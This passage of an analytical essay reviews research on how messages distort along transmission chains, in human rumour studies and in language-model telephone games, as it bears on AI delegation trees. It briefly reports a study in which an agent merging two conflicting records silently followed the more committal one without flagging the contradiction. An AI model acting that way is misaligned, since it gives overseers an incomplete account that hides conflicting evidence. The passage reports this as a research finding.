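Variants also came to suit particular audiences. The health-care text spread mostly among liberals, but conservatives passed on a version about people dying "because the government is involved with health care". Versions of an alert about an abducted child gave the same car and number plate but put the abduction in Kentucky, Canada, Quebec or "Washington", and sometimes in several places at once. People presumably found a local abduction more worth passing on, so versions with the wrong place could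 spread well. But Adamic and colleagues didn't measure whether false variants spread better in general.

Rewording can also turn a true message into a persuasive falsehood. In *Learning through the Grapevine*, Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2019) describe a tweet about a "street style shooting" in London's Oxford Circus, which meant the filming of an advertisement. Within minutes, others were warning of a shooting in progress and telling people to stay safe.

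They also work out how much such errors matter. Suppose a message is either "yes" or "no" and each hop reverses it with probability µ. After *t* hops, it matches the truth with probability

½[1 + (1 − 2µ)^*t*].

With µ at 5%, the chance that a message is right is 80% after five hops and 67% after ten. The root can still recover the truth if enough independent messages reach her, because slightly more than half of them will be right. At 5%, the number she needs grows by about 23% with each extra layer, while the number of leaves at least doubles if each node has two or more children.

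People may also be more likely to pass on surprising messages, but a root who knows this can allow for it. A few people who pass on a favourite message regardless of what they have heard do far more damage. Jackson and colleagues show that learning from long chains is typically impossible if the root doesn't know exactly how common these people are and which messages they favour.

People in this model sometimes fail to pass a message on, but they never have to choose between messages. In a delegation tree, a parent who picks one of three reports discards the other two, so the root doesn't see the majority it would need to see.

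### Rumours that stayed accurate

Caplow (1947), in *Rumors in War*, studied informal communication among American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War. As Shibutani recounts, many reports became more accurate as they spread. The soldiers were in danger and tried to check what they heard, and details dropped out when officials denied them. Reports travelled along a few established paths, and people who proved unreliable tended to lose their place in them. Reports that contained numbers did get distorted, which would be a problem for the hospital's trial of 600 patients.

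Workplace rumours seem to be accurate too. According to RIT's *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them*, Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia found that most were about 95% accurate. The figure comes from employees and public relations professionals describing rumours they had experienced. The respondents in DiFonzo and Bordia's *Corporate rumor activity, belief and accuracy* were senior communications executives and heads of public relations firms. People may better remember rumours that turned out to be true, so the real figure could well be lower.

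A rumour can also reach everyone intact and still be false. In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) planted a rumour at a girls' school after the principal abruptly removed four pupils from class. The researchers had invented the rumour, which linked the four to some missing examination papers. They found no distortion as it spread, unlike in controlled retelling experiments. When the issue was important to the pupils, they also speculated far more and came up with new rumours.

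Danger alone doesn't make people judge rumours accurately. German soldiers invading Belgium in the First World War believed that Catholic priests were inciting civilians to murder and that church towers held machine guns. The soldiers had expected no resistance, and they used what they believed about French irregular fighters in 1870 to interpret the guerrilla tactics they met. Shibutani notes that rumours tend to become more plausible as they develop, because people challenge details that don't fit and add others that do. Official denials helped determine which details survived in the Pacific, whereas soldiers in Belgium seem to have judged details largely by their expectations.

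In the encyclopedia entry *Rumors*, DiFonzo draws a similar contrast between established workplace grapevines, where rumours tend to be accurate, and the aftermath of natural disasters, when they tend to be false. He attributes accuracy partly to people's ability to check rumours, as Caplow's soldiers could by asking superior officers. In one laboratory study, rumours also stayed more accurate along a chain if each teller and listener could discuss them. People who want to find out the facts are also more accurate than people who want to please a listener or feel good about themselves.

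Twitter users can often look a story up, but they seldom lose much by sharing a false one, and many don't know the person who posted it. Soldiers and office workers face the consequences of false stories and meet their sources again. These conditions probably explain much of the difference between the settings, although no study varied them one at a time. The studies also measured different things, since Caplow examined whether reports changed, while Vosoughi and colleagues counted how many people shared them unchanged.

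Like Caplow's soldiers, a parent agent needs a correct answer. But it may have no way to check a report, and a newly started subagent has no record of past reliability for the parent to consult.

### Crowd-written corrections

X lets volunteers attach corrections, called community notes, to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows everyone the ones rated helpful. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) compared posts that received a displayed note with similar posts that didn't, before and after the note appeared. Displaying a note reduced later reposts by 61% on average. X's recommendation algorithm doesn't demote posts with notes, so the drop must have come from users' own choices. The drop was smaller for political posts and influential accounts, but about the same among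 left-leaning and right-leaning users.

To cancel a *w* of 1.7, a note would have to make each reader about 41% less likely to share. Reposts fell by 36% in the first hour after a note appeared and by 53% in the second. Part of the later drop occurred because fewer reposts meant fewer people saw the post. These posts also aren't the ones that Vosoughi and colleagues studied. Still, a visible correction may remove much of the advantage that false stories had on Twitter.

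But most notes arrive too late. On average, posts that received a note got half of their first 36 hours' reposts within about six hours, while the median note took 18 hours to appear. As a result, notes reduced total reposts by only 15%. Chuai and colleagues estimate that the reduction would have been 52% if every note had appeared two hours after the post. In a delegation tree, a section reader can avoid this problem by holding back the doctor's account until someone has checked it.

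## Telephone-game experiments with people

A rumour usually gets shorter as it passes through ten people, so it is hard to tell whether the retelling or the shortening distorted it. Delegation trees have the same problem, because parents both pass reports on and condense them. An experimenter can separate the two effects by controlling what each person reads.

### Passing on and shortening

Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, started with 16 abstracts of about 2,000 characters each from papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran eight chains for each abstract. (Their "cascades" are transmission chains and don't involve rational copying.) The first online worker in a chain cut the abstract to 1,000 characters, the second cut that summary to 500, and later workers cut it to 250, 125 and finally 64 characters, or roughly ten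 words. Workers were told to convey the most important information and couldn't copy and paste.

The researchers also collected eight control summaries of each abstract at each length, all written directly from the original abstract. The control summaries were as short as the chain summaries, so any difference between the two must come from passing the text on repeatedly.

The researchers listed the main facts in each abstract. Three people then judged whether each summary captured a fact fully, captured only its essence, left it out or contradicted it. They were not unanimous in a third of cases, so the researchers reviewed every judgement themselves.

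The chains did worse than the controls, especially on the most important information. Chain summaries represented the study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than control summaries of the same length. The chains preserved less important details better. At 64 characters, facts about the participants made up 29% of the facts that chain summaries captured fully, compared with 14% for the controls. Conclusions made up 4%, compared with 13% for the controls.

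Even when a chain summary still contained the conclusion, the next worker was less likely to keep it than someone who had the whole abstract, perhaps because people who read only a summary have trouble recognising what the study was for. Among workers who read the original abstracts, those who scored well on a quiz about the topic lost significantly fewer facts than those who scored badly. Within the chains there was no significant difference, presumably because an expert can't restore what an earlier worker has left out.

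Most of this is loss, although some kinds of information were lost more than others. Workers also did some selecting within each text, since they had to decide which claims to keep. But the claims that survived more often than expected were dull, true details about who took part, rather than persuasive falsehoods.

A chain can also help. At each hop, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues identified the best of the eight summaries of an abstract and examined the next worker's summary of it. For most kinds of fact, that next summary was as good as a control summary or better, probably because a clear 500-character text is easier to condense than 2,000 characters of jargon. The exceptions were the study's conclusion and the general description of the treatment or habit studied. So a good section reader might help the hospital committee's chair more than the original documents would, though perhaps not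 with the main finding. The researchers could identify the best summary only by comparing all eight with the abstract, which a parent who hasn't read the source can't do.

### How a chain reversed a finding about coffee

One of the abstracts described a study of 229,119 men and 173,141 women aged 50 to 71. Coffee drinkers were more likely to die during the study, but less likely after adjustment for smoking and other differences. *Coffee's Impact on Health and Well-Being*, a 2025 review, reports a 10% to 15% reduction in the risk of death for people who drank at least two cups a day.

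In one chain, the changes were minor at first. The second summary gave the number of women as 173,131, a typing error. The study had measured both total deaths and deaths from particular causes, but the third summary mentioned only the risk of death. The last summary contradicted the study's conclusion.

The finding was easy to reverse because it had two parts, and without the adjustment for smoking, all that remains is that coffee drinkers die sooner. Unlike the random loss of whole claims, losing a condition can make a true claim false. Shortening a false claim is much less likely to make it true. Loss can therefore create falsehoods that no leaf wrote, and some of these will be simple and striking enough that a parent higher up is likely to choose them. Contradictions were also more common in the chains than in the controls, and the gap tended to widen as the summaries got shorter.

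Staying close to the original wording gave some protection against losing facts. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from the chains that preserved the facts about equally well but differed in how many of the abstract's key phrases they kept, such as "mortality" or the number of participants. In the first hops, it made little difference which summary the next worker received. In later hops, workers lost fewer facts when they received the summary with more key phrases. The researchers acknowledge that counting key phrases is only a rough measure of close wording.

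A message's wording can also survive after its meaning is lost. As the chains went on, key phrases that had survived so far became more likely to survive the next hop, while surviving facts became less likely to. A summary may still mention coffee and death but get the relationship between them wrong. Direct quotation, a stricter form of close wording, is one of the defences that tie claims to their sources.

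### Claims outlast their caveats

Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, measured what happens to hedges and other signs of reliability in a single retelling. In experiments with more than 5,000 participants, some listened to a one-minute economic forecast and recorded a voice message passing it on. The forecast predicted either a rise or a fall, and sounded either reliable or unreliable. Speakers earned more if their message changed listeners' beliefs by about as much as the original did, so they had a reason to be faithful.

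One retelling lost 34% of the information about what the forecast predicted and 91% of the information about how reliable it was. People who heard the original forecasts changed their beliefs about twice as much after a reliable one as after an unreliable one, but those who heard the retellings changed theirs about equally after both.

When asked, the speakers remembered how reliable the forecast was, and on average they considered its reliability as important to pass on as the prediction itself. But it didn't come to mind while they were talking. When they saw a reminder on the recording screen to communicate both, reliability was no longer lost at a higher rate than the prediction. Stating the forecast and its reliability as percentages didn't solve the problem.

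This supports Wentworth's claim that well-meaning people drop caveats when they report upward. But speakers also left out signs of strength. Retelling made unreliable forecasts seem more reliable and reliable ones less so, by similar amounts, so forecasts didn't seem more reliable on average.

In the selection model, losing this information would probably move the persuasive advantage *w* towards 1. Suppose a parent who can see that a false report is weak is half as likely to pass it on as she would be with a sound one. If the signs of weakness disappear, she may treat the two alike, which would raise *w* from 0.5 to about 1. Her choices would then neither filter out the falsehood nor favour it.

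In real hierarchies, the loss may be more one-sided. Graeber and colleagues cite a RAND study of the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. Several qualifiers disappeared when officials turned the estimate into an executive summary, and as the draft went up the chain of command, people treated its conclusions as more definite.

### Alarm outlasts reassurance

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied how people pass on information about a possible danger. They ran 15 chains of up to ten people, none of whom knew much beforehand about the topic, a controversial antibacterial agent called triclosan. The first person in each chain read six press articles with differing views of triclosan, then discussed it with the second person for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to the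 third, and so on.

Much of the content disappeared. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Of these, 13 reached the second speaker's conversation and three reached the end, all distorted. People along the way added seven new pieces, two of which survived. Across all the chains, a piece that got past the first two speakers had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each further hop. At that rate, about a third of these pieces would survive another five hops.

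Different chains kept different information. On average, 53% of the information the first speaker gave in one chain was missing from what the first speaker said in another. By the tenth speaker, the figure was 87%. One chain ended up focused on Greenpeace protests, another on breast-feeding and a third on environmental damage. The chains were therefore not converging on the same facts.

The tone changed more consistently. Statements that triclosan was dangerous lasted longer than statements that it was safe or well controlled. According to Moussaïd and colleagues' fitted curves, the tenth speaker made about 11% as many reassuring statements as the first, and about 24% as many alarming ones. The ratio of alarming to reassuring statements therefore grew by a factor of about 2.2 over nine hops, or roughly 9% per hop. That is a small advantage in the selection model, where a *w* of 1.09 would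 raise the share of falsehoods from 1% to only about 2.3% over ten layers, even with very many reports per parent.

The alarming statements were also not necessarily false, since the dangers of triclosan were in dispute. Personal anecdotes didn't last detectably longer than other kinds of information, which is slight evidence against the idea that a vivid case, like the story of the man of 44, will always beat drier evidence. But with only 15 chains, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

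The change in tone looks more like drift than selection between reports. People who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to drop reassuring statements and keep or add alarming ones, and less worried people tended to do the opposite, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners moved about 45% of the way from their earlier attitude towards chemicals in food and cosmetics to the tone of what they heard.

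Moussaïd and colleagues simulated what this might lead to in longer chains. Suppose a message starts with ten alarming and ten reassuring statements, and every speaker's level of concern is 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. At each hop, the speaker adds an alarming statement with probability 0.65 and otherwise removes one. The speaker also removes a reassuring statement with probability 0.65 and otherwise adds one. On average, the message gains 0.3 alarming statements and loses 0.3 reassuring ones per hop. After ten speakers it has about 13 alarming statements and seven reassuring ones, and after about 33 it has no reassuring ones left, even though each speaker is only moderately worried. In the full simulation, speakers also adjust their own level of concern to what they hear. After 50 hops, most messages were either strongly alarming or strongly reassuring, and the effect was stronger when everyone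 in the chain started with the same view.

The simulation matched the real chains reasonably well at the tenth person, but its extreme results at 50 hops depend on the assumption that speakers keep pushing the message in one direction. Someone whose concern is 0.65 might instead stop pushing once about 65% of the message is alarming.

### Drift towards what people already believed

Frederic Bartlett pioneered this kind of experiment in *Remembering* (1932). As Moussaïd and colleagues recount, he had British participants pass on a Native American story, which gradually changed to fit their cultural expectations. A mathematical result suggests that a story could change this way even if everyone in the chain reasons correctly from what they hear.

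Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, were interested in how languages change as each generation learns from the last. In their model, each person sees some data *d* that the previous person produced, adopts a hypothesis *h* about what lies behind it, and produces new data for the next person. Everyone starts with the same prior, *p*(*h*), which is how likely they consider each hypothesis before seeing any data. They then update it by Bayes' rule:

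*p*(*h*|*d*) = *p*(*d*|*h*)*p*(*h*) / *p*(*d*).

Each person adopts a hypothesis at random, with these updated probabilities. If someone considers a hypothesis 80% likely, she adopts it 80% of the time.

Suppose that everyone in a chain starts out 70% sure that the hospital's new drug harms the liver. Each person hears one word from the previous one, "harmful" or "harmless", which matches the speaker's belief 90% of the time. A listener who hears "harmless" gives "harmful" a probability of

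(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 21%.

If she hears "harmful", the probability is 95%. The chance that a later person believes the drug is harmful depends on the first person's belief and the number of hops:

| Hops | First person believes "harmless" | First person believes "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 88% |
| 2 | 45% | 81% |
| 5 | 65% | 72% |
| 10 | 70% | 70% |

After ten hops, what the first person believed makes practically no difference. The chance is 70% either way, the same as the prior, because the first person's evidence enters the chain only once while the prior influences every listener.

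The proof first shows that a chain that has reached the prior stays there. If a speaker's hypothesis follows the prior, the data follow *p*(*d*), and the chance that the listener adopts *h* is the sum of *p*(*h*|*d*)*p*(*d*) over all possible data, which equals *p*(*h*). A standard theorem about random processes then guarantees that the chain reaches the prior from any starting point, provided that it can eventually move from every hypothesis to every other. More informative messages slow this convergence but don't change the final distribution.

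The result is different if people always adopt the likelier hypothesis instead of choosing at random. With a 70% prior, each listener believes what she hears. Errors are equally common in both directions, so by the end of a long chain the two beliefs are equally likely. With a 95% prior, a listener believes the drug is harmful even if she hears "harmless", so everyone after the first person believes it is harmful. Griffiths and Kalish show that in such cases the outcome depends on how much information people pass on as well as on the prior. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* describes the related idea that repeated transmission often amplifies weak learning biases.

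All of this is drift, because nobody in the model has rival messages to choose from. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* reports an experiment on how people pass on systems of colour words. It likewise treats such chains as a way to observe cultural change without anything like selection.

Drift towards a prior can make reports more accurate. If the hospital's readers rightly believe that approved drugs rarely cause liver failure, a long chain will tend to lose the false story about the 44-year-old man, but it would be just as likely to lose a true report of liver failure. The chair would then learn what her readers believed before they opened a document, which she could have found out by asking them.

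The assumption that everyone has the same prior is unrealistic for thirteen people on a committee but less so for copies of one model. A tree with many branches is better protected than a chain because several children can bring the parent separate evidence, while each person in the chain hears only from the one before.

### Remembering a story and choosing it

In many chain experiments, participants read a text and then write down what they remember. If frightening details last longest in such a chain, that may be because people remember them better. *Corpses, maggots, poodles and rats* (Eriksson and Coultas, 2014) therefore divides transmission into three phases: choosing what to receive, storing and recalling it, and choosing what to pass on. Only the first and third phases are selection, because better memory for some stories is a form of uneven loss.

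Eriksson and Coultas tested the phases with urban legends in more and less disgusting versions. One experiment involved only memory, while in another, participants chose what to read and pass along. The more disgusting versions lasted longer in both. Stubbersfield's 2022 review, *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, adds that participants were more likely to choose a disgusting legend even when they had seen only the headlines.

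In *Chicken tumours and a fishy revenge*, 120 people recalled urban legends in chains of three. They recalled highly emotional legends more accurately than less emotional ones, whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant, so the memory effect isn't limited to disgust. This effect should matter less in a delegation tree, where a section reader has the reports in front of her as she writes and her choice of what to pass on matters more.

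Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001) studied that choice directly in *Emotional selection in memes*. After controlling for factors such as how true a legend seemed, they found that people were more willing to pass on the more disgusting ones. When they wrote several versions of the same legend, people preferred to pass on the most disgusting version. The argument about delegation trees requires this kind of selection for something other than truth. But as with rumours on Twitter, the effect is probably weaker for a section reader who has to answer a question.

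Danger may matter more. Stubbersfield cites research finding that people were more likely to believe information about hazards than about benefits, and judged those who warned of a threat more competent. A leaf that reports that the drug caused a man's liver to fail might therefore seem more competent than one that reports that nothing unusual happened to 40,000 patients. In another experiment, however, participants ranked headlines by how much they wanted to read the story, and legends about threats ranked no higher than legends about social relationships.

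None of these experiments measures how often people pass on a false report instead of a true one. Every chain that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran began with an accurate abstract, so any falsehoods arose later in the chain. Heath and colleagues controlled for truth, so their results show that disgust has an effect of its own, but not whether people would pass on a disgusting falsehood over a dull fact. An experimenter could test this preference for false reports by giving each participant one true and one false report on the same question and letting them pass on only one.

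Most of the chains also had a single branch, partly because trees are expensive. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave each summary only one successor because the cost would otherwise have grown exponentially. Following a message over three hops takes four people in a chain, but 40 in a tree where each person passes it to three others. Language models are far cheaper participants, and researchers have begun running telephone games with them too.

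## Telephone-game experiments with language models

In a telephone game, a language model has access to the whole text while rewriting it, whereas a person retelling a story may have forgotten part of it. The results therefore show only how models rewrite a text and which parts they keep, without the effects of memory that complicate many human chains. Researchers can also run games with models for many more hops than games with people.

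### A news story after a hundred hops

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed each text along 100 separate chains of 100 hops. Every participant was a fresh copy of Gemini 3.0 Flash that received only the previous copy's message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. At the end of each chain, one more copy rewrote the last message for a human reader.

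The first text was an invented 195-word news story about a city that plans to renovate three libraries. Ghafouri and Ferrara listed 26 details in it, and on average 34% of them reached the end of the chain. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 hops. After that, the messages settled at about nine details in roughly 50 words. The city's name survived in every chain, and sums of money and quantities also lasted well. But half of the hedges disappeared after one hop, and half of the quotations and percentages disappeared within three hops.

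*EAIR* (2026), a study of AI agents in company workflows, reports that summaries dropped a manager's hedge at the first hop in 137 of 146 cases. Even a shallow delegation tree would therefore lose a typical hedge. Graeber and colleagues found that people also lose hedges quickly with voice messages.

The library experiment had no control summaries like those of Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, so it can't separate the effect of passing a text along from the effect of shortening it. Even a single 50-word summary of the story would have left out a lot.

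The chains also changed the meaning of some details that survived. In the original story, a councilman who voted against the renovation says its budget is likely to increase and mentions a 2019 parks project that cost 40% more than planned. In the version that Ghafouri and Ferrara later showed to readers, the libraries face "potential budget overruns of up to 40%." The councilman's comparison with a different project has become a risk estimate that nobody in the original story made, and readers can't tell that it came from an opponent. Because the estimate is specific and alarming, a parent choosing between reports might well prefer one that includes it to a more accurate one.

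Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude from the library story that chains delete information rather than replace it. Another of their texts suggests that this isn't always so. It began as a five-sentence post by someone moving to Seattle for a new job, whose last day at their old job was March 15. In the version that readers saw, March 15 is the first day of the new job. That version also adds that the person wants to live in one of three named areas and insists on being close to the light rail. A short, vague message may leave more room for invention than a detailed one.

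### A default level of confidence

Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, meant to convey the same facts with different degrees of confidence. They ranged from calling the evidence speculative and tentative to calling weight loss a "biological certainty". The texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness, and after 100 hops they had all converged on about 4.4. The most hedged texts gained about 1.7 points and the most assertive lost about 2.3, so the model weakened overconfident claims slightly more than it strengthened hedged ones.

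Assertiveness of about 4.4 is an attractor, because texts moved towards it from both sides. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, propose a way to measure attractors. They score some property of each text at the start and end of its chain, and fit a straight line that predicts the final score from the initial one:

final score = *I* + *s* × initial score.

If *s* is 0, every text ends with the same score whatever its initial score, and if *s* is 1, the differences between texts persist in full. The strength of the attractor is 1 − |*s*|, and its position is the score that a chain leaves unchanged, *I*/(1 − *s*). For example, if *I* is 4 and *s* is 0.1, a text with an initial score of 0 ends at 4, and each extra initial point adds a tenth of a point to the final score. The attractor then has a strength of 0.9 and a position of 4/0.9, or about 4.4. The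 sweetener texts roughly followed this example.

The result resembles the chains of Griffiths and Kalish, in which the first person's beliefs soon make no difference. In a delegation tree, this effect would make an overconfident false report sound somewhat less certain, but it would also make a cautious report sound more certain. The junior reader's statement that liver failure in the registry was "probably no more common" and her colleague's flat claim that the drug caused the 44-year-old man's liver failure might reach the chair sounding equally certain. She could then no longer use the stated confidence to tell which evidence was stronger.

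This applies to a message that travels alone, but a model that has to reconcile two messages may prefer the more committal one. In 50 cases in *EAIR*, an agent had to merge two records that disagreed. It followed the more committal record 41 times and the other nine times, and it never pointed out the contradiction. In the selection model with two reports per parent, this preference corresponds to a *w* of about 4.6. Here *w* measures the advantage of committal reports over tentative ones, not of false reports over sound ones. But the hospital's false report is more committal than the registry finding, so a model with this preference would favor the false report.

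### How much freedom the instruction leaves

The strength of an attractor depends partly on the models' task. Perez and colleagues ran chains of 50 hops with six models, most of them small, starting from 20 texts written by people. They told the models to rephrase each text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it for a new text, or to continue it. They then scored the results for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length. Attractors were weakest when the models rephrased, stronger when they took inspiration and strongest when they continued the text. Of the four properties, toxicity had the strongest attractor, and toxicity scores quickly fell to nearly zero.

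Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains used the instruction "Share the important parts", which leaves a model more freedom than "rephrase without changing the meaning". A parent in a delegation tree has even more freedom when it combines several reports into one answer. Drift might therefore be stronger in delegation trees than in chains of careful rephrasing. However, Perez and colleagues measured the tone and form of texts, not whether they were true.

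They also found that results after one hop may not predict results after many. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's first versions were less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine hops Llama3-8B's were much less toxic. A developer who tested only a single layer to find the less toxic model would have picked the wrong one for a deep tree.

Translation would seem to leave a model very little freedom, but it still goes wrong when repeated. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate texts from English into another language and back again, up to 100 times. One sentence was about a lorry driver who received a fine after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. It went back and forth through Thai:

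- After two rounds, the load was a single slab and the car was worth "up to" £50,000.
- After ten, a bus had received a $50,000 fine because a large rock had fallen off it.
- After 50, the rock had hit the bus, causing an explosion, and the $50,000 was compensation.
- After 100, a small car had received the compensation.

The number 50,000 stayed the same throughout, but it was first the value of a car, then a fine and then compensation. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues saw something similar in chains of people, where key phrases could remain after the facts they belonged to were lost. A figure that reaches the root unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the claim is accurate to the original.

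The loss was much slower through French. In the news articles, facts disappeared four to five times as fast through Thai, depending on the model. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that this is because the models were trained on less Thai. A chain that mixed two models did worse than either model alone through French, and through Thai it did better than the weaker model but worse than the stronger one.

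Lowering the temperature and using a stricter prompt both reduced the distortion. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a temperature near zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level, whereas at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. A model told to translate without adding, omitting or changing any detail preserved more facts than one told only to translate. Each test used 30 news articles and one small model. Ghafouri and Ferrara used a temperature of 1 and a loose instruction, so a careful operator might see less distortion than they did.

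These remedies have limits in a delegation tree. Reducing randomness stops a message from changing further, but it doesn't restore what the first few hops removed or correct the errors they introduced. It probably also makes copies of a model even more likely to be persuaded by the same messages. A parent that must condense three reports into one can't follow an instruction to omit nothing.

A strict instruction can also make an experiment's results look too reassuring. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of social simulations with language models, attributes the high accuracy of one 15-agent telephone game to an instruction to be as accurate as possible. The audit also objects that models in such games only paraphrase and have no lasting memory or beliefs, and it cites Perez and colleagues as an example. This objection is a good reason not to treat the chains as models of human society,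 but it matters less for delegation trees, where a new subagent often starts with no memory and a text to condense.

### Arguments that compete for space

Most of these results are about loss and drift. To study selection, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote two texts that each contained four competing arguments, one strong and one weak on each side. One text was about whether to allow apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family homes. Its strong arguments were about affordability and the character of the neighbourhood, and its weak ones were about the environment and local democracy. The other text was about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Its strong arguments were about free speech and physical safety, and its weak ones were about educational value and the university's reputation.

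A strong argument here is one that readily comes to people's minds and that they find relevant and persuasive. Ghafouri and Ferrara based their choices of strong and weak arguments on a 2007 study by Dennis Chong and James Druckman, who had surveyed people about related arguments on similar issues. A language model then rated the new arguments and ranked the strong ones above the weak ones, but no people rated them.

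For each argument, Ghafouri and Ferrara chose eight words or phrases and counted how many were still in the text after 100 hops. When one text contained all four arguments, the strong ones kept 25% of these words or phrases on average and the weak ones kept 14%. This gap is far too consistent across the 200 chains to be chance. Which side an argument supported made almost no difference. Arguments in favour kept 19% and arguments against kept 20%.

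When each argument travelled alone, most of the gap disappeared. It was 0.04 for housing, and for the university the weak arguments did slightly better than the strong ones. The results for four of the eight arguments show the contrast:

| Argument | Strength | Content kept alone | Content kept with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech | Strong | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Physical safety | Strong | 0.28 | 0.29 |
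| University's reputation | Weak | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Environment | Weak | 0.34 | 0.14 |

With competition, the weak arguments lost an average of 15 percentage points and the strong ones lost three, which is the pattern expected from selection. But the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .13), meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 13% of the time if strength had no effect on the losses. The test compared only four strong arguments with four weak ones. The chains provide clear evidence that these strong arguments scored higher than their rivals, but much weaker evidence that competition generally harms weak arguments more.

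The scoring may also have created part of the gap. The word list for free speech includes both "free expression" and "expression", and the list for safety includes both "physical safety" and "safety". A text that only names these two arguments therefore scores two out of eight, or 0.25, for each, while naming educational value or reputation earns one out of eight. The version of the university text that readers later saw does little more than list all four arguments as parts of a "four-pillar framework". It treats them alike, but by a count of exact matches it scores 0.25 for each strong argument and 0.125 for each weak one. That difference of 0.125 is nearly the whole gap of 0.133 that Ghafouri and Ferrara measured for this topic. The scoring could also explain why the gap appeared only when the arguments competed, if texts are reduced to headings mainly when they have to cover four arguments.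 The order of the arguments may have mattered too, since the strong ones came first and third in both texts.

Even if the gap is real, it shows selection for persuasiveness, not falsehood. Whether an argument counted as strong or weak did not depend on whether it was true. For example, new buildings can both make parking harder and reduce carbon emissions, but only the claim about parking is part of a strong argument. To measure *w*, Ghafouri and Ferrara would have needed to include arguments they knew to be false.

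The preference was also modest for such long chains. After 100 hops, the strong arguments had kept about 1.8 times as much of their content as the weak ones. The gap opened within the first 20 hops, at about 3% per hop, and didn't keep compounding after that. The models in these chains could keep a little of every argument, so a parent with room for only one report might select more harshly.

### What readers made of the final versions

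Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each type of text. Some read the original and others read a version from the end of a chain.

For the library story, the share of factual questions that readers answered correctly fell from 81% to 42% because the final version left facts out, not because people remembered it badly. The questions covered four facts. The final version included the cost and the level of public support, which 78% and 88% of its readers got right, but omitted the number of new jobs and the name of the councilman who objected, which almost nobody got right. Readers noticed that something was missing and rated the final version as less sufficient for forming an opinion.

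Readers noticed no such problem with the sweetener texts. On a scale from 1 to 7, the credibility of a hedged text rose from 3.8 to 4.4 after it passed through the chain, and that of an assertive text rose from 3.4 to 4.3. Readers also found both final versions more convincing and were more willing to share them, so the chains had increased the texts' memetic fitness.

In the hedged text, a guess ended up presented as a research finding. The original says that preferences "might simply shift elsewhere" if people eat less sugar, and calls the outcome uncertain. The final version cites "recent research" and says that the calories saved are "typically offset by compensatory eating habits". Readers' willingness to share the text rose from 3.2 to 4.2. Wentworth's argument about highly optimized messages requires parents to make messages more persuasive by rewording them, and this happened in the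 chain without anyone asking for it.

The comparison probably overstates the effect because the originals were deliberately extreme. One called the sweeteners "vague alternatives to sugar". Almost any editor would have made them more credible, and a single hop might have been enough. The chains also did not improve everything. Readers of the original university text gave it 6.5 out of 7 for presenting both sides fairly, but readers of the final version gave it only 4.5. Readers of the final version were also less confident in their own position on the speaker, although the average position was the same.

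### Do models keep bad news?

People in chains tend to keep alarming and disgusting details, so models trained on human writing might do the same. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) tested this with an early version of ChatGPT in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. They took stories from five earlier experiments with people and had the model summarise each one in three steps, with each summary based on the one before. Like the people, the model kept negative events better than positive ones. It also tended to interpret ambiguous events negatively, such as a man taking an old woman's bag. From a report on a running shoe, it kept the warning that the strap could cause sprained ankles and dropped less serious complaints, such as a fabric that might smell.

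Most of the change happened in the first summary, so Acerbi and Stubbersfield concluded that a single summary is enough to reveal these preferences. They ran only five chains per story, all with one model that is now very old.

A much larger study of single summaries points the other way. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political news articles from the AI features of three web browsers. The summaries were mostly calmer than the articles:

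| Tone | Articles with this tone whose summaries had less of it | Articles without it whose summaries added it |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 56% | 2% |
| Negativity | 35% | 9% |
| Fear | 21% | 12% |

The summaries were also fairly accurate. In an average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The rest contained something that the article neither confirmed nor contradicted, which was often accurate background information. If 2.5% of the correct claims became false at each hop and were never corrected, 12% would be wrong after five hops and 22% after ten. Real chains may be more accurate, since the first summary of a long article seems to change much more than later ones do.

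Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains also weakened strong feelings. The chains started with posts about leaving a job, each written to express one emotion, and a model picked the main emotion in each later version. After 100 hops, 96% of the anxious posts were still mainly anxious and 94% of the angry ones still mainly angry, though both had become less negative. Only 4% of the disgusted posts were still mainly disgusted, and most of the others had become hopeful. Eriksson and Coultas found that people instead tend to preserve disgust when they pass on urban legends. The difference probably comes from training that discourages offensive language, since the disgusted post was full of insults. This explanation also fits the rapid disappearance of toxicity in the chains of Perez and colleagues, who found that texts became more positive when the instructions were open-ended.

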